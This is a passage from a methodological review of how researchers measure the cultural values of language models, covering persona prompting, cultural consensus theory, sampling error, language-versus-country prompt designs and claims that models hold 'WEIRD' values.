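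Santurkar and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards each group. They stated the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, put it in a short biography, or told the model to pretend to be a member. Most models moved closer to the group, but only modestly, and the groups that the models had represented poorly were still poorly represented. Those models are now more than three years old.

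The more recent *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the hospital's problem. It divided the 2,012 Singaporeans in the latest World Values Survey by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, one or two at a time, which gave 98 overlapping groups. It then compared the groups' most common answers to 214 questions and scored how much they differed on each, from 0 (all the same) to a maximum of 1. The groups differed most on religious values, with an average score of 0.318, and least on trust and membership of organizations, with 0.084. Forty-nine questions scored 0. So the hospital has good reason to separate its patients by group on questions about religion, but much less on questions about trust in other people.

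Sometimes researchers must combine characteristics to identify the right group. When asked how much they worried about a war involving Singapore, women aged 35 and over most often said "very much", while women under 35 and men of every age most often said "not much". Splitting the sample by sex alone or by age alone would have made this difference less clear.

When Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to answer as a typical member of a group, it picked the group's most common answer 57.4 percent of the time. The models they tested did better with young, male, Chinese and Christian personas than with others. Training smaller models on the answers of 50 groups raised accuracy on 48 other groups by an average of 17.4 percent, but widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups on measures of how far off an answer is. The 48 groups were not entirely new to the models, because they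 were combinations such as young Buddhists, whose members had already contributed to the training answers of "young people" and "Buddhists".

### Cultural consensus theory, step by step

Esin Durmus, who worked on OpinionQA, later led a study comparing models with whole countries. Her team acknowledged that it was "unclear what to do when people within a country have dissenting opinion". *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) addresses this problem with cultural consensus theory, which A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced to anthropology in 1986. The theory treats a culture as a set of shared answers that the researcher doesn't know in advance. The researcher uses people's responses to estimate those answers and how closely each person follows them.

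She starts with a table $R$ that has a row for each of $N$ respondents and a column for each of $M$ questions. From this she builds the agreement matrix, an $N \times N$ table holding the correlation between every pair of respondents across all the questions. Take four invented neighbours who answer a set of questions about family duties. Ana, Ben and Chloe's answers correlate at 0.6 with one another, and Dan's correlate at only 0.2 with each of theirs:

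$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.6 & 1 & 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 & 1 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The next step is to find the first factor, the single pattern that accounts for as much of this agreement as possible. Mathematically it is the matrix's first eigenvector, and it gives each respondent a loading $v_n$. Ana, Ben and Chloe have equal loadings, and Dan's is a little under half of theirs. Pothugunta and Lalor turn loadings into competence scores by dividing them by the 99th percentile of all loadings, so that samples of different sizes are comparable:

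$$c_n = \frac{|v_n|}{Q_{99}(|v|)}$$

Ana, Ben and Chloe score 1, and Dan scores 0.46. "Competence" means only that a person's answers follow the shared pattern, so Dan may understand his neighbours well but disagree with them.

The consensus answer to a question is an average that gives more weight to people with higher competence:

$$\tilde{y} = \frac{\sum_n c_n R_n}{\sum_n c_n}$$

If Ana, Ben and Chloe answer 2, 2 and 3 on a ten-point scale and Dan answers 8, the plain average is 3.75 and the consensus answer is 3.1.

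The last step shows whether there is a consensus worth estimating. Each factor has an eigenvalue $\lambda$, which measures how much of the agreement matrix it accounts for. The variance explained by the first factor is

$$VE = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_N}$$

The first factor explains 57 percent of the variation in the four neighbours' answers, and the second explains 23 percent. If the neighbours instead formed two pairs, with a correlation of 0.6 inside each pair and none between the pairs, the first two factors would each explain 40 percent. The four people would then belong to two groups, and an average of their answers could describe a view that none of them holds. A researcher should therefore look at both factors. If the second is nearly as large as the first, she should split the group and test the parts.

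The method has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, a correlation is unaffected by the level of the answers, so Ana's and Ben's answers correlate perfectly even if Ben always answers three points higher. Second, the formula for competence drops the minus sign from a loading, so someone who consistently takes the opposite view can get the same score as someone who shares the consensus. This matters most in divided groups, where a researcher most needs the check.

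### Consensus among people and models in ten countries

Pothugunta and Lalor applied consensus theory to World Values Survey data from 10 countries in 12 domains. They chose the countries by ethnic fractionalization, the probability that two people drawn at random belong to different ethnic groups. The "single-culture" group was Japan (0.011), the Netherlands, Armenia, Greece and Germany (0.168). The "multi-culture" group was the United States (0.491), Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru (0.657). The index uses ethnic shares from around 2000 and doesn't measure values, so calling Germany "single-culture" assumes that it has one culture, which consensus theory is supposed to test.

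The ten models included GPT-4o and several from the Llama and Qwen families. Each answered for every country under six prompt wordings, which gave 60 sets of answers per country. In one analysis, the researchers added these sets to the human sample as extra respondents. Human respondents had the highest average competence on happiness, migration, trust, social norms and political participation, but some models scored higher in other domains. A model can score higher than people by staying close to the majority view.

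They also estimated one consensus for the people and another for the models, and compared the two. The match is the share of questions on which the two consensus answers round to the same option. The variance gap is the models' variance explained minus the people's, so a positive gap means the models agree with one another more than the people do.

| Domain | Match, single-culture | Match, multi-culture | Variance gap, single-culture | Variance gap, multi-culture |
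|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.121 | 0.228 |
| Religious values | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.176 | 0.167 |
| Science and technology | 0.480 | 0.360 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.360 | 0.440 | −0.305 | −0.031 |

On corruption and religion, the models mostly gave the same consensus answers as people but exaggerated how much people agree on them. On science and technology, the models agreed with one another on answers that often differed from the human consensus. Larger models generally had higher variance gaps, and the wording of the prompt mattered less than the domain.

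The prompts may account for some of the exaggeration. Four of the six wordings asked how someone from the country would answer, and the researchers set the temperature to zero, which leaves little randomness. A model that perfectly predicted the typical Peruvian's answer would give that answer every time, however much Peruvians disagree. Sixty such answers therefore should not be treated as a sample of 60 Peruvians. The study did not measure the models' default answers, because every prompt named a country.

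The variance gap differed significantly between the two groups of countries only in the happiness domain, with a *q*-value (the expected share of false alarms among results at least this strong) of 0.036 after correction for testing 12 domains. Political culture and security came close, both at 0.093. The match did not differ significantly in any domain.

Even the happiness result may have little to do with ethnic diversity. The researchers list five questions for this domain, all about how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, a cash income, shelter or safety from crime at home. These are facts about people's lives, and nearly everyone in Japan or the Netherlands can give the same answers. The single-culture group contains mostly rich countries, while three of the five multi-culture countries are in Latin America. Five countries in each group are too few to separate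 the effect of ethnic mix from the effects of income and region.

The variance gap is also the wrong figure for choosing a unit, because it can be near zero either when people and models both agree strongly among themselves or when neither group does. To decide whether Malaysia is one unit or several, a researcher needs the variance explained among all Malaysians and among Malay, Chinese and Indian Malaysians separately.

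### Recruiting communities directly

Researchers who reuse a national survey can study only the groups its designers recorded. Yao and colleagues instead recruited their own participants and collected the answers in a dataset called Re³Culture. They report more than 700 participants in their abstract, and their breakdown by country adds up to 924: 210 in China, 186 each in Japan and South Korea, and 342 in Singapore.

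After screening people for a lasting tie to the community, the researchers selected participants who varied in age, gender, and other characteristics they expected to matter locally. These were region in China, residence in a major metropolitan area in Japan and South Korea, and ethnicity in Singapore. As recruitment continued, they gave priority to groups that still had too few participants, but they did not try to match national proportions. They also required some familiarity with language models, which probably excluded some of the oldest and poorest people.

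The screening required Singaporeans of every ethnicity to report an affiliation with Singaporean culture. A Malay Singaporean who felt closer to Malays across the border might not have qualified, so we can't use the sample to tell whether Malays in both countries would make a better unit.

Yao and colleagues used Schwartz's questionnaire to compare parts of each community with the whole. Samples from a single subgroup, such as one age band or one region, were further from the full community than random samples were. This was true even of random samples containing only a fifth of the participants, so sample size does not explain the difference. Replacing the community with one from another country also increased the distance. A developer who consults only young people in Seoul is therefore likely to misjudge the values of South Koreans as a whole.

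Participants reported both their own values and those they believed their community expects, and the two profiles differed. Perceived expectations can lag behind people's current views or repeat stereotypes. Researchers have to say which profile they are using, since "the values of Koreans" could mean either.

### The cost of small units

Yao and colleagues report that demographic groups within a culture differed by an average of 0.306 points on Schwartz's values, compared with 0.354 between cultures. These figures may overstate how much age or region matters relative to country, because smaller groups have less accurate averages, and this alone makes them look more different from one another.

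The standard error measures how far a sample's average typically falls from the population's average. For a random sample of $n$ people whose answers have standard deviation $s$, it is $s/\sqrt{n}$. The table assumes $s = 1.2$.

| Sample | People | Standard error | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country in the World Values Survey | 1,200 | 0.03 | ±0.07 |
| A community of the smallest size in Re³Culture's design | 150 | 0.10 | ±0.19 |
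| About a quarter of that community | 38 | 0.19 | ±0.38 |
| The smallest group that Tan and colleagues accept | 30 | 0.22 | ±0.43 |

If two groups have the same true average, their sample averages will still differ by about 0.22 on average with 38 people in each group and 0.11 with 150, because halving the error takes four times as many people. If the groups in Re³Culture had these sizes and the standard deviation assumed here, removing the noise would leave real differences of roughly 0.21 within cultures and 0.34 between them. Subgroups would still matter, but clearly less than country. The correction would be smaller if people's scores varied less than this.

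Small samples are a bigger problem when a researcher reduces each group to its most common answer. Suppose 40 percent of a group prefer one option and 35 percent another. In a sample of 30, the less popular option will come out ahead about a third of the time. Tan and colleagues checked for this problem and found that the most common answer's lead over the runner-up was no smaller in small groups than in large ones. This doesn't rule out the problem, because the same lead is weaker evidence from 30 people than from 1,000.

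Using more groups also makes chance matches more likely. With 98 groups, the one nearest to a model may rank first only because of sampling error. A researcher can reduce this risk by averaging over many questions, merging groups that give similar answers, or estimating the effects of age and religion from the whole sample. The Ghent study supports the last approach, at least in Europe, because it found that the effects of country and social characteristics are largely additive.

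Recruiting more people is expensive. Yao and colleagues paid about $15 per participant-hour in China and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore, including fees to recruitment firms. They used these firms because Prolific, a website that many academics use to find participants, had only dozens of people available in China and in Singapore.

### Simulated respondents as a substitute

Yao and colleagues found that random samples of a community's real members matched its answers on Schwartz's questionnaire much more closely than members simulated by language models did. Researchers may be tempted to fill small groups with simulated members because having a model answer as, for example, a 70-year-old Eurasian Singaporean costs a fraction of a cent. The study tested recent models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, as well as models developed in Japan, South Korea and Singapore and models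 the team had trained on cultural data. Describing a culture or a person in the prompt brought the models' answers closer to the community's, but not as close as those of the random samples.

The simulations also understated human diversity. When the researchers varied the person described in the prompt, the models' answers varied less than those of the corresponding human subgroups. Some of the human variation must be sampling noise, but the finding is consistent with the exaggerated consensus on corruption and religion, and with text-davinci-003's near-unanimous approval of Biden. Because the three studies used different models and methods, a quirk of one study's design is unlikely to explain the pattern.

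Compression leaves simulated answers closer to some groups than to others. In most of the cultures, they were closer to the answers of people aged 18 to 44 than to those of older people, and closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what they personally valued. In Singapore, they were closer to Chinese, Malay and Indian participants than to smaller groups such as Eurasians. Noise could again be part of the reason, because an inaccurate average for a small group will usually be further from the model's answer. Even so, a researcher who uses simulated people to make up for missing Eurasian participants is relying on models where the evidence that they are accurate is weakest.

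### Whether communities are a necessary unit

Yao and colleagues call cultural communities "a necessary intermediate unit" between one set of values for everybody and a separate set for each user. A single set hides real differences between populations, while a set for each user requires a lot of data about that user, and a developer has none about new users. Yao and colleagues' strongest argument is that some questions aren't about the user's own preferences. Someone who asks how much money to give at a colleague's wedding wants to know what the couple and the guests will expect, which can only be learned from their community.

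Their results support a weaker claim, that Japanese participants are a poor substitute for Korean ones and one subgroup is a poor substitute for a whole community. But their four communities are also four countries. They did not compare these with groups that cross borders, such as older Buddhists in all four, or test whether a community target serves users better than one based on age, religion and the user's answers to a few questions.

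Knowing a person's community also does little to predict that person's values. If 20 percent of the variation in a value lies between communities, which is high for survey data, knowing someone's community reduces the typical error in predicting their answer by only about 11 percent. Yao and colleagues allow for this in their appendix by describing community information as a starting estimate that shouldn't override what users say about their own values. On that reading, a community's values are a sensible first guess when the developer knows little about the user, and the right standard when the question is about what other people expect.

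## Separating the effect of language from the effect of country

A developer often knows nothing about a new user except the language she writes in. Researchers also use language to stand in for country when they ask a model a survey question in Arabic and compare its reply with Egyptians' answers. Many also name Egypt in the prompt. If the reply then differs from the reply to an English prompt that names no country, they can't tell whether the language or the country caused the difference.

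In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024) base this use of language on two working assumptions, that a language can stand in for its dominant culture and that a culture mostly produces its texts in one dominant language. If both hold, Arabic text contains Egyptians' views, and an Arabic prompt is a reasonable way to bring them out.

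### Where the two assumptions fail

The assumption that a language stands for one culture works for Icelandic but not for the most widely spoken languages. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, list the languages used in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The surveys used only Spanish in 12 Latin American countries and territories, and only Arabic in seven countries from Morocco to Iraq. Nearly all respondents in the United States and Australia answered in English, but so did 86 percent in Kenya and 81 percent in Singapore. All respondents in France answered in French, as did about a quarter of those in Canada and Switzerland. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that people give French texts from France more weight than those from Senegal. A French prompt may therefore be a fair test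 for France but a poor one for Senegal.

The assumption that a culture writes in one language is false in Nigeria, where 55 percent of the survey's interviews were in English, 28 percent in Hausa, 14 percent in Yoruba and 3 percent in Igbo. In the Philippines, the survey used seven languages, and the most common accounted for only 45 percent of interviews. These figures understate the variety of languages people use, because they count the languages of the questionnaires. The survey lists only Hindi for India and only Spanish for Bolivia. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that Egyptians sometimes post their opinions in English and don't use Modern Standard Arabic, the language of the study's prompts, in daily conversation.

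The same study measured how much the prompt's language matters. The researchers matched 303 Egyptian respondents with 303 Americans of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They told four models to answer 30 questions as each person, in English and in Arabic. They scored agreement with the real respondents' answers from 0 to 100, giving partial credit for close answers.

| Model | Egyptians, English prompt | Egyptians, Arabic prompt | Americans, English prompt | Americans, Arabic prompt |
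|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.08 | 50.15 | 65.95 | 63.77 |
| AceGPT | 46.15 | 49.49 | 54.55 | 51.12 |
| Llama 2 | 47.95 | 44.67 | 63.90 | 62.29 |
| mT0 | 45.16 | 46.69 | 53.20 | 57.75 |

The country's own language gave the better score in six of the eight comparisons, but it never changed the score by more than five points. Even in Arabic, GPT-3.5 matched Americans about 14 points better than it matched Egyptians. These are old models, and because every prompt also named the respondent's home region, such as Cairo, the experiment can't show the effect of Arabic alone, only what it adds to that information.

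### The four-condition design

To separate the effects of language and country, a researcher asks the same question in English and in the local language, with and without naming the country in each. In an invented example, she asks a model for advice on family conflicts and scores the replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
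| English | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Native language | 3.7 | 3.1 |

Switching from English to the native language lowers the score by 0.3 when the prompt names no country and by 0.1 when it does, so the average language effect is −0.2. Naming the country lowers the score by 0.8 in English and by 0.6 in the native language, so the average country effect is −0.7.

The interaction measures how much the effect of language depends on whether the prompt names the country:

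$$(3.1 - 3.2) - (3.7 - 4.0) = +0.2$$

If the effects added up, the score with both changes would be 4.0 − 0.3 − 0.8 = 2.9. It is 3.1 because the two cues overlap. A user who writes in Hindi has already strongly hinted that she is Indian, so saying that she is Indian adds less.

A study with only the first and last conditions (English with no country named, and the native language with the country named) would measure a drop of 0.9 but could not separate the effect of language from the effect of country. Language accounts for 0.3 of the 0.9 if the researcher changes the language before naming the country, and for 0.1 if she changes it afterward.

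A large effect also isn't necessarily an improvement. Suppose the country's people score 3.5 on the same scale. The English reply with no country is 0.5 too individualist, and naming the country makes it 0.3 too collectivist. Switching to the native language without naming the country changes the score much less, but leaves it only 0.2 away from 3.5.

### Advice to users in ten countries

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) applied this design to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models received ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to leave a degree chosen by one's parents, accept an arranged marriage or report a relative to the authorities. The ten countries were Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Germany, the United States and Japan. The prompt named the country in an added sentence such as "I am from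 India."

Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated the 840 replies on the same kind of five-point scale. Their ratings correlated at only 0.575, and the audit used the average of the two.

| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.23 | 3.71 |
| Native language | 3.94 | 3.74 |

The pattern resembles the invented example. Naming the country lowered individualism by 0.52 in English prompts and by 0.20 in native-language prompts. Switching from English to the native language lowered it by 0.29 when the prompt named no country, and made almost no difference when the prompt named one.

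The figure of 4.23 is the least reliable of the four. It comes from only ten replies per model, and the instructions to the judges described the user as American. In the other three conditions, the instructions described the user as coming from one of the other nine countries. A judge who believes the user is Indian might rate the same advice differently, and that difference would look like an effect of the prompt.

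Nigeria provides a partial check because the audit treated English as its native language. The Nigerian prompts that named no country therefore had the same wording as the American ones, and only the judges' instructions differed. The replies to these Nigerian prompts scored 4.17, close to the 4.23 for the United States, so the judges' knowledge of the country seems to have mattered little in this case. When the prompt named Nigeria, the score fell to 3.77 in one run and 3.78 in another. This drop of about 0.4 is the audit's clearest evidence that naming a country changes the advice.

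The next table gives results for each model. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and brackets give the 95 percent interval. The last column is in points on the five-point scale.

| Model | Effect of naming the country, in English (*d*) | Effect of native language, no country named (*d*) | Effect of native language, country named (points) |
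|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.211 (−1.86 to −0.72) | −0.750 (−1.42 to −0.18) | +0.139 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.613 (−1.28 to −0.06) | −0.322 (−1.00 to 0.28) | +0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.546 (−1.35 to 0.13) | −0.388 (−1.13 to 0.27) | −0.144 |

Jeripity Venkata describes the country effect as large for all three models. But Claude's interval includes zero, so the audit can't rule out that naming the country made no difference to Claude's advice.

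The last column avoids the weak baseline because it compares replies to the same dilemmas for the same countries. When the prompt named the country, using the native language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist. The *p*-values (the chance of a shift at least this large if language had no effect) were 0.017 for Claude and 0.034 for Gemini. A cautious threshold for testing three models would be about 0.017, so Claude's result is borderline and Gemini's misses it. Jeripity Venkata concludes from a *p*-value of 0.097 that GPT-5.4 ignores language, but that model's shift was two-thirds the size of Gemini's. The models may well react differently to language, but the audit is too small to establish how.

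Averaging over languages also hides an outlier. Hindi prompts that named no country scored 3.15, while the other seven non-English languages scored between 3.90 and 4.10. A hint about the user's location can't fully explain this, because Japanese and Korean point to a country at least as clearly as Hindi does. Possible causes include the models' Hindi training data, the translation of the prompts and the judges' ideas about India.

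The audit also compared the advice with the World Values Survey and found it 0.76 points too individualist on average. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, while advice to Japanese users was 0.43 points too collectivist. These figures are less reliable than the comparisons between prompts because the benchmark for each dilemma was a single survey question, and the one for arranged marriage was about divorce. Several benchmarks are also exactly 1 or 5. If the scale is absolute, as claimed in the audit, this would mean everyone in the country gave the same extreme answer.

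### A pull towards four countries

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) covers more questions and models. The researchers gave ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, 63 items from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey in 11 languages. They paired each language with one country, such as Portuguese with Brazil, and repeated each prompt 12 times, which produced 332,640 responses.

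The original plan included prompts that gave no perspective, but some models responded to these sometimes as a person and sometimes as an AI. GPT-4, for example, sometimes called leisure time very important and sometimes not at all important, explaining that an AI doesn't need any. The main analysis therefore used prompts that asked for the perspective of "a human", a person from a named country or, for Arabic, an Arab person. The "human" prompts come close to measuring a model's default answer, but they still tell the model to answer as a human.

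For each country, the researchers correlated the models' answers to 23 World Values Survey questions with the average human answers. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly across questions. The English "human" prompts, which the study uses for the United States, can also serve as the baseline for the other ten countries. The table groups the published correlations by the four conditions.

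| Human answers from | English, "a human" | Native language, "a human" | English, group named | Native language, group named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| China | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| India | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Russia | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Netherlands | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Average of the ten countries | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

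On average, switching language raised the correlation by 0.09 and naming the group raised it by 0.17, but doing both raised it by only 0.19. The two cues therefore overlap in this study too, even though it used different questions, models and scoring. But switching to Hindi raised agreement with Indians more than naming India in English did, and switching to Russian lowered agreement with Russians.

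The researchers also checked whether the models ranked the countries correctly on each question, for example by rating religion as more important for Egypt than for the Netherlands. When English prompts named the group, the models' answers had an average correlation with the human answers of 0.44 on the World Values Survey questions and 0.53 on Hofstede's dimensions. In the native language, the correlations fell to 0.38 and 0.28. Changing the language changed the models' answers about as much as naming the group did, but mostly in ways unrelated to real differences between countries.

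Whatever the prompt, the models' answers stayed closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Average correlations were between 0.60 and 0.75 for these four countries and no higher than 0.39 for any other. When an English prompt asked for an Indian person's perspective, the answers correlated at 0.72 with Americans' answers, 0.67 with Germans' and 0.20 with Indians'. All ten models showed a similar pattern, including those from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

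People in the four countries gave similar answers to the 23 questions, so a model that resembles the Dutch will also resemble the Japanese, and its resemblances to the four countries are not separate biases. Because the study covered only 11 countries, an untested one such as Sweden might be closer to the model than any of them.

Asking in English for an Arab perspective moved the models' answers furthest from those of the four countries. But the answers then correlated more strongly with those of Iranians (0.67) and Turks (0.62) than with those of Egyptians (0.48). The Egyptian survey left out four of the questions, all about sex, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the models seem to have matched the region better than the country.

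### Whether language preserves differences between countries

Many users never state their country, so it matters how much language alone affects a model's answers. Vicario and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini 13 questions about whether acts such as tax evasion, abortion and political violence can be justified. They used the official survey wording in each language, named no country and asked each question ten times. For countries with several survey languages, they weighted the model's answers in each language by the share of interviews conducted in it.

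They then measured how far apart any two countries $a$ and $b$ were, first in the surveys and then in the model's answers:

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}(v_{a,i} - v_{b,i})^2}$$

Here $v_{a,i}$ is country $a$'s average answer to question $i$, and $I$ is the number of questions. If people in two countries differ by 3 points on every question, but the model's answers in their languages differ by only 1, the distance shrinks from 3 to 1.

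The model's answers varied considerably between languages but did not preserve the differences between countries. Western countries were closer to much of the rest of the world in the model's answers than in people's, mainly because of the questions on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. Distances among Western countries, and among non-Western ones, were mostly the same or slightly larger. On political violence, the model's answers varied more between countries than people's did.

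Part of the convergence comes from the method. Argentina and Guatemala receive identical answers because their prompts use the same language and don't name a country. Kenya's score is 86 percent English, which would place it near Britain even if the model had no bias. Shared languages can't explain convergence for Thailand or Vietnam, because no other country on the list shares their survey languages, so results for such countries would be the better test. The study also tested only one small model of the GPT-4 generation. It shows that a model can use many languages without reproducing their speakers' moral disagreements, but not whether the model would have reproduced them if the prompts had named the country.

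### Translation faults as a rival explanation

A language effect can also arise because the translated question has a different meaning. *LLMs and Cultural Values* gives an example from the World Values Survey's own translations. The English version asks about "having casual sex", the German about frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic about sex outside marriage. A model may give a more disapproving answer in Arabic because the question describes a different act, even if it would judge each act the same way in every language.

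The right translation depends on the comparison. A researcher who wants to know whether a model agrees with Egyptians should use the survey's official Arabic wording, even if it has faults, because that is what Egyptians answered. If she wants to measure the effect of language, she needs versions that mean the same thing in each language, and the official translations may not. If she prompts in English and names Egypt, the model answers the English question while the human answers come from the Arabic one, and the two questions may differ in meaning.

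For the long dilemmas in the audit, Jeripity Venkata used Google Translate and did not have a professional check the translations. He acknowledges that formal Hindi is more deferential than casual English, which could draw more deferential advice from a model. He replies that naming the country had a large effect even in English, where Hindi's formality plays no part. This supports the country effect, but formality could still explain some or all of the language effect, because comparing Hindi with English changes both language and formality. Scoring adds another uncertainty, because if the models replied in the language of the prompt, the judges had to rate Hindi and English texts on the same scale.

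*LLMs and Cultural Values* used translations edited by native speakers, which removes the worst faults. A researcher can also translate the Hindi prompt back into English and give it to the model without naming a country. If the reply differs from the reply to the original English prompt, the wording is at least partly responsible. Comparing several independent translations would show how much of the shift depends on the translator.

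### What a shift under cultural prompting shows

The two forms of cultural prompting test different things. Asking a model to reply as an Indian person tests how well it can represent Indians' answers, while saying "I am from India" before asking for advice tests how it treats a user who states her nationality. She may want advice that suits her family's expectations, or she may be asking a chatbot because she disagrees with them. So even a model that predicts Indian opinion accurately could have good reason not to repeat it to her.

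A shift towards the named country also doesn't prove that the model understands the people there. *LLMs and Cultural Values* asked Gemini for a Dutch person's ideal job, and Gemini described leading bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. Llama several times began with "Comrade" when asked to answer as a Russian. Stereotyped answers like these change a lot with the country named, and they could still score well on questions where the stereotype happens to be right.

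Stereotypes can also move a model's answers in the wrong direction. In the audit, saying "I am from Japan" in English lowered the average score to 3.50, from 4.23 for English prompts that named no country. But Japan was the most individualist of the ten countries on the audit's survey benchmarks. Jeripity Venkata attributes the mismatch to an old image of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded. The benchmarks are too weak to prove this, but the example shows why researchers have to check the direction of a shift as well as its size.

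A successful shift shows that the model can represent a group, but not what its default answers are. GPT-5.4 may describe Nigerian opinion well on request, but a Nigerian who writes in English without mentioning Nigeria sends the same text as an American with the same problem. A user who writes in Hindi may get a different default answer, so researchers who report a model's default answers should say which language they used.

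## Labelling a model by the origin of its training data or developer

Researchers usually want to explain the default answers they measure, and they may attribute a difference between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to one being a Western model and the other a Chinese one. "Chinese model" can mean that the company is in China, that most of the training text is in Chinese, or that Chinese people judged the model's answers. Any one of these can be true without the others, so the label doesn't identify which of them might explain the difference.

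A company in Beijing might train a model mostly on English web pages, removing pages that could get it into trouble with the Chinese authorities. It might then train the model further on conversations between users and an American chatbot, and pay people in Kenya to rate the results. The company and, in a sense, the filtering would be Chinese, but most of the text would be English and the raters would be Kenyan.

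### The facts behind a label

A label such as "Western" or "Chinese" can stand for any of seven facts about a model, and outsiders can learn much more about some of these facts than about others.

| Fact | What a researcher would need to know | What developers usually make public |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the text | The share in English, Chinese, Hindi and so on | A rough statement at best |
| Authors' countries | Where the writers live or grew up | Almost nothing |
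| Website location | Which sites supplied the text, and where they are based | Little |
| Filtering | Which pages the developer removed or favoured | A general description at best |
| Raters | Who judged the model's answers, and under what instructions | Little |
| Written principles | Who wrote the rules, and what they ask for | The text, for some models |
| Developer's headquarters | Where the company is based | The answer, nearly always |

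OpenAI said in 2023 that most of GPT-4's pretraining text and most of its post-training data were in English, as Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) note in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*. That doesn't show which countries the English came from. Anthropic publishes the constitution, or set of principles, that it uses to train Claude, but readers can't tell from it who wrote the pretraining text. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared 19 models in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They did not try to identify what caused the differences they found, because they lacked detailed information about how developers had made most of the models.

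The language of a text doesn't reliably identify its writer's country. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained small models on a collection of English-language news that records each article's country. After filtering, it held about 27 million articles, and 11.5 million of them (42 percent) came from Africa and Asia. The collection isn't a random sample of the web, so this figure can't be applied to GPT-4's training data, but it shows how much English text can come from outside the West. Counting by website causes a different error, because a Nigerian who posts on an American forum adds to the American total, although her opinions may be typical of Lagos.

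### From Western text to Western values

The usual argument is that models learn from mostly Western text and therefore have Western values. It needs four premises, each with its own evidence:

1. **Most of the text comes from Western authors.** The evidence would be a count of the training text by author's country, made after filtering.
2. **The text expresses the values that Western survey respondents hold.** People who publish online are not a random sample of their country, and an article about euthanasia may report both sides. A researcher would have to code the opinions in a sample of the text and compare them with surveys.
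3. **Pretraining turns the most common views in the text into default answers.** A model could instead learn many countries' views and give whichever one the prompt suggests. To test this, a researcher would question models pretrained on different countries' text before any post-training.
4. **Post-training leaves those defaults roughly as they were.** Here she would put the same questions to one model before and after post-training.

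These premises would let her predict Western answers from Western text. Many researchers instead infer Western text from Western-looking answers. To make that inference, she must also rule out other causes, such as a company policy of favouring tolerance and equal rights.

### The paper that called models WEIRD

The WEIRD label for language models comes from *Which Humans?* (2023), in which Atari, Xue and colleagues gave three kinds of test to an OpenAI model they call simply GPT.

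One study first used the World Values Survey, sampling 1,000 responses from the model to each question and comparing 262 variables with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group made up of Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest.

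The next test measured thinking style by asking which two of three words go together, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard". People in WEIRD societies tend to choose hair and beard, which belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often choose hair and shampoo, which are used together. The researchers gave GPT 20 such triads 1,100 times and compared its choices with those of 31 human populations. Its choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Nearly all of the human data came from visitors to a research website, who may not be typical of their countries.

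Finally, GPT had to list ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". Like people in WEIRD societies, it mostly gave personal characteristics and seldom family ties or social roles. The comparison is loose because the human participants described themselves, while the model described an average person.

The paper's best-known number is a correlation of −.70 between a nation's cultural distance from the United States and the similarity of GPT's survey answers to the national averages. Atari and colleagues measured similarity by correlating GPT's answers with each nation's averages, and they took cultural distance from a published measure available for 49 nations. Distance accounted for about half of the variation in similarity (0.70² = 0.49). The correlation comes from the survey, although the paper's abstract attributes it to cognitive tasks.

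The correlation is less informative than it appears. If a model answers as Americans do, countries whose values are far from Americans' will also be far from the model's, so we should expect a strong negative correlation. It also doesn't show why the model resembles Americans. The researchers think the training data is the most likely reason ("WEIRD in, WEIRD out"), but they did not examine the data. That explanation doesn't easily account for Uruguay, which was one of the two populations nearest to the model even though Uruguayans can have written only a tiny share of the text.

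### Splitting WEIRD into its parts

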